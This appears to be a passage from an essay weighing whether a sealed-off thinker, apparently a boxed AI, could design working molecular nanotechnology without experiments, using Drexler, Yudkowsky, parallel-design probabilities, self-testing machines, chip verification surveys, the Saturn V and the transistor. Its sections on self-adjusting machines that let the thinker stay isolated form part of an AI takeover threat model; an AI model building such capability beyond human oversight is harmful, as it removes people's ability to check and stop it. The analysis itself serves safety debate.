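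*Nanosystems* has held up fairly well as an argument that nanotechnology is possible. The economist Robin Hanson, who is otherwise critical of Drexler in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, thinks little in the book is likely to be very wrong. Getting from that argument to a working design is harder. Drexler says an early design may leave a million details open, and that these are options the engineer can adjust later, unlike gaps in a scientific theory. That is true of a rocket bracket, which can be a little longer or shorter, but less obviously true of an untried chemical reaction, where every option may fail.

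### Yudkowsky's defence of the method

In the essay *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* (2007), Yudkowsky defended Drexler against people who called nanotechnology pseudoscience because nobody had seen a nanofactory. He replied that nobody had seen a powered aeroplane before the Wright brothers built one either. "All flying machines crash" was true of every machine until then, but it was a superficial generalisation, and a precise theory of aerodynamics could explain the crashes and also predict that the Wrights' machine would fly. In the same way, he thought, the fact that nobody has seen a molecular gear is no reason to reject the physics in a simulation of one. He argued that anyone who says the gear would behave differently must either know of a flaw in the simulation or be inventing new laws of physics.

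He is right that a machine's novelty is a poor argument against it. But the choice he offers the critic is less difficult than it sounds, because simulations of this kind have well-known flaws. Many treat atoms as balls joined by springs that can't break, so they can't show a gear reacting with a stray molecule. A critic can also accept the simulation but doubt that anyone could arrange the atoms that way. The Wrights are an awkward example too, since their calculations badly overestimated the lift of their 1901 glider, and they turned to a wind tunnel for better figures.

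Yudkowsky claims less than his analogy suggests. Nobody has calculated a whole nanofactory atom by atom, he writes, and the case for one depends on abstract reasoning, which sometimes goes wrong even when it starts from the best theories. He calls the feasibility of diamond machines "merely a best guess" and says it won't be a scientific belief until somebody builds one. One commenter said Drexler's nanotechnology was roughly where flight was in 1900, since nature had working examples that people partly understood. Another wanted experimental results that pointed towards Drexler's motors before believing in them.

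### Many tries and many parts

A designer who has several promising options can try them all. Suppose 11% of designs work, which is about the rate for the small proteins that OpenAI's models designed, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of twenty works is

$$1-0.89^{20}\approx0.90$$

If a machine needs ten such parts, and all of them have to work at once, its chance is

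$$0.11^{10}\approx3\times10^{-10}$$

At this rate, someone testing only whole machines would have to try nearly three billion different ones for an even chance of success. Someone who could test each part separately would need about nine tries per part on average, or about ninety altogether.

A sealed-off designer can't test the parts, but could include forty versions of each one in the machine, arranged so that any version that works will do the job. Each group of forty then has a 99% chance of including a working version, and there is about a 91% chance that all ten groups do. This is probably the best use of parallel tries, but it only works if the bad versions do no harm. A protein that fails to stick to its target may drift away, whereas a gear of the wrong size jams the gears next to it.

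These figures also assume that the designs fail independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an assumption behind all twenty designs is false, and that none of them works if it is. For the average success rate to stay at 11%, each design must work about 16% of the time when the assumption is true. The chance of at least one success is then

$$0.7\times(1-0.843^{20})\approx0.68$$

instead of 0.90, and even ten thousand designs can't raise it above 0.70. Real designs do share their luck in this way. In the protein tests, one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. If the five targets had about equal numbers of designs, twenty tries at the hard one would have had only about a 27% chance of producing a success.

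The one-shot post claims that even 10,000 parallel attempts wouldn't produce a nanobot, because the necessary data don't exist anywhere. If the designs were independent, a success rate of one in a thousand would be plenty. The claim therefore holds only if the rate is far lower or nearly all the designs would fail for the same reason. A careful thinker could guard against a shared failure by basing different designs on different assumptions, though it can only vary the assumptions it knows it is making.

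### Machines that test themselves

The post's critic also suggested that a plan could have experiments built into it. A machine that tested and adjusted itself wouldn't need to send results back to the AI, whereas people usually imagine a laboratory reporting each result so that the AI can design the next experiment. The critic gave no examples, arguing that any example would understate the possibilities.

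There are plenty of simple ones. Someone who designs a heating system doesn't need to know how draughty the house is, as long as the boiler is powerful enough and there is a thermostat. In electronics, Harold Black worked out in 1927 how to make a precise amplifier from imprecise parts by feeding a fraction $\beta$ of the output back to oppose the input. If the parts alone would amplify a signal $A$ times, the whole device amplifies it

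$$\frac{A}{1+A\beta}$$

times. With $\beta=0.01$, an $A$ of 10,000 gives 99.0 and an $A$ of 20,000 gives 99.5, so doubling the strength of the parts changes the result by only half a per cent. Drexler, in *Nanosystems*, likewise discusses repeated measurements, systems that stop when something goes wrong, and spare components.

The immune system does this with molecules. It shuffles pieces of genes to make an enormous variety of antibodies, and when one sticks to an invader, the cell that made it multiplies. This lets it find proteins that bind to molecules our ancestors never encountered.

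Self-testing would greatly shorten the search for the machine that depends on thirty quantities. If the machine could try the ten possible values of each quantity in turn, and recognise the right one each time, it would finish in at most 300 trials. It would need observations to do this, just as a thermostat needs a thermometer and an antibody has to meet the invader. Self-testing is therefore a form of experiment, and titotal's claim that new technology requires experiments still holds. But the thinker would not have to see the results. It could stay sealed off permanently while its machine found the right values, without months of correspondence between an AI and a laboratory.

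However, the part of the machine that does the testing must work on the first try. The designer also has to foresee what will need adjusting, since a thermostat can correct a boiler's temperature but not a gas leak. The Nottingham group's microscope could measure forces between single atoms, but nothing in the instrument could repair its tip on diamond, so the tip had to go back to a piece of metal.

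### Chips and rockets at the first attempt

Chip designers have strong reasons to get a chip right the first time, since a new version can cost millions of dollars and add months of delay. *First-silicon success* means that the first version to come back from the factory can go into production without a redesign. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that 5% of chip designers in its survey with the Wilson Research Group had achieved this, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier rates of 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022.

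The fall is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) notes that the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the earlier figures aren't directly comparable. The 2026 survey had 320 participants who worked on chips, so if all of them answered, 5% is sixteen people. Siemens EDA also sells software that designers use to look for mistakes.

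These failures happened despite extensive checking. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) finds that checking takes about half of project time. Siemens (2026) announced in April that it and the chipmaker Nvidia had run trillions of cycles of a design in a few days, before anyone manufactured the chip. Those trillions of cycles represent only a short period of actual use, since a finished chip running at two billion cycles a second completes a trillion in about eight minutes.

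Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that the hardest failures now come from how parts interact. A product can fail even when every block of its chip has passed its own tests, because the blocks, the software and the power supply must also work together under real conditions. Designers of a nanofactory would face the same problem with far less familiar parts.

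But the survey isn't very strong evidence against a patient thinker. A chip that fails this test may have a single flaw in an otherwise working design. Logic errors are still a major reason for redesigns, and an immortal could find them by checking, because they are mistakes in reasoning about a system whose rules people wrote. He would have more trouble with timing and power faults, which depend partly on how the physical chip behaves.

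The Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, did much better on its first flight. NASA launched it on 9 November 1967 with all three stages live, although the first two had never flown, and the flight went almost perfectly. So a machine with millions of parts can work the first time it is used, as the untested uranium bomb did.

Engineers had tested nearly everything in the Saturn V before it flew. Versions of the third stage had already flown on a smaller rocket. In 1965 they loaded a second stage on the ground until it broke, at about 144% of the heaviest load they expected in flight. The first-stage engines took the most work. Their burning fuel sometimes pulsed violently enough to destroy the engine, and nobody could calculate how to prevent it. The engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the pulsing died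 away within a tenth of a second. This took about 2,000 full-scale firings.

The finished engine illustrates Drexler's principle, because the details of the burning remained unpredictable but no longer mattered. The engineers found that design by experiment, though, and couldn't have derived it from the rocket equation. Even then, the second Saturn V shook badly during its flight in April 1968, two of its engines shut down early, and another failed to restart.

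### Where reliable parts come from

In the discussion of the one-shot post, one reader pointed out that engineers simulate a transistor in detail only once, then treat it as a simple component and can design circuits with millions of them. A thinker would therefore need difficult physics only for its basic parts, but somebody has to find those parts first. Responding to Drexler's pipe example, the post's author agreed that engineers keep unpredictable behaviour within limits, but thought that finding designs that do this takes a lot of experimentation, at least for something like a reliable transistor, if not for a pipe. The author expected the same of molecular machinery.

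The transistor's history supports the author's argument. In 1945 the physicist William Shockley calculated that an electric field should control the current in a thin layer of silicon well enough to make an amplifier. Colleagues who tried it detected almost no effect. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the silicon inside. In December 1947, during experiments on such surfaces, he and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor, which was a different kind from Shockley's. Engineers got Shockley's kind, now used in nearly all chips, to work well only after they learned in the late 1950s to grow an oxide layer on the silicon that reduced the trapping of electrons at its surface.

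Shockley's idea was right. A thinker who knew quantum mechanics could in principle have discovered the trapped electrons and the oxide by calculation, but Shockley, a very good physicist who had the right laws, missed them. A designer with today's library can build on the transistor and decades of measurements of how it behaves. For placing carbon atoms on silicon, the best-tested part so far is the tool in Ottawa, whose basic step fails about one time in fifteen.
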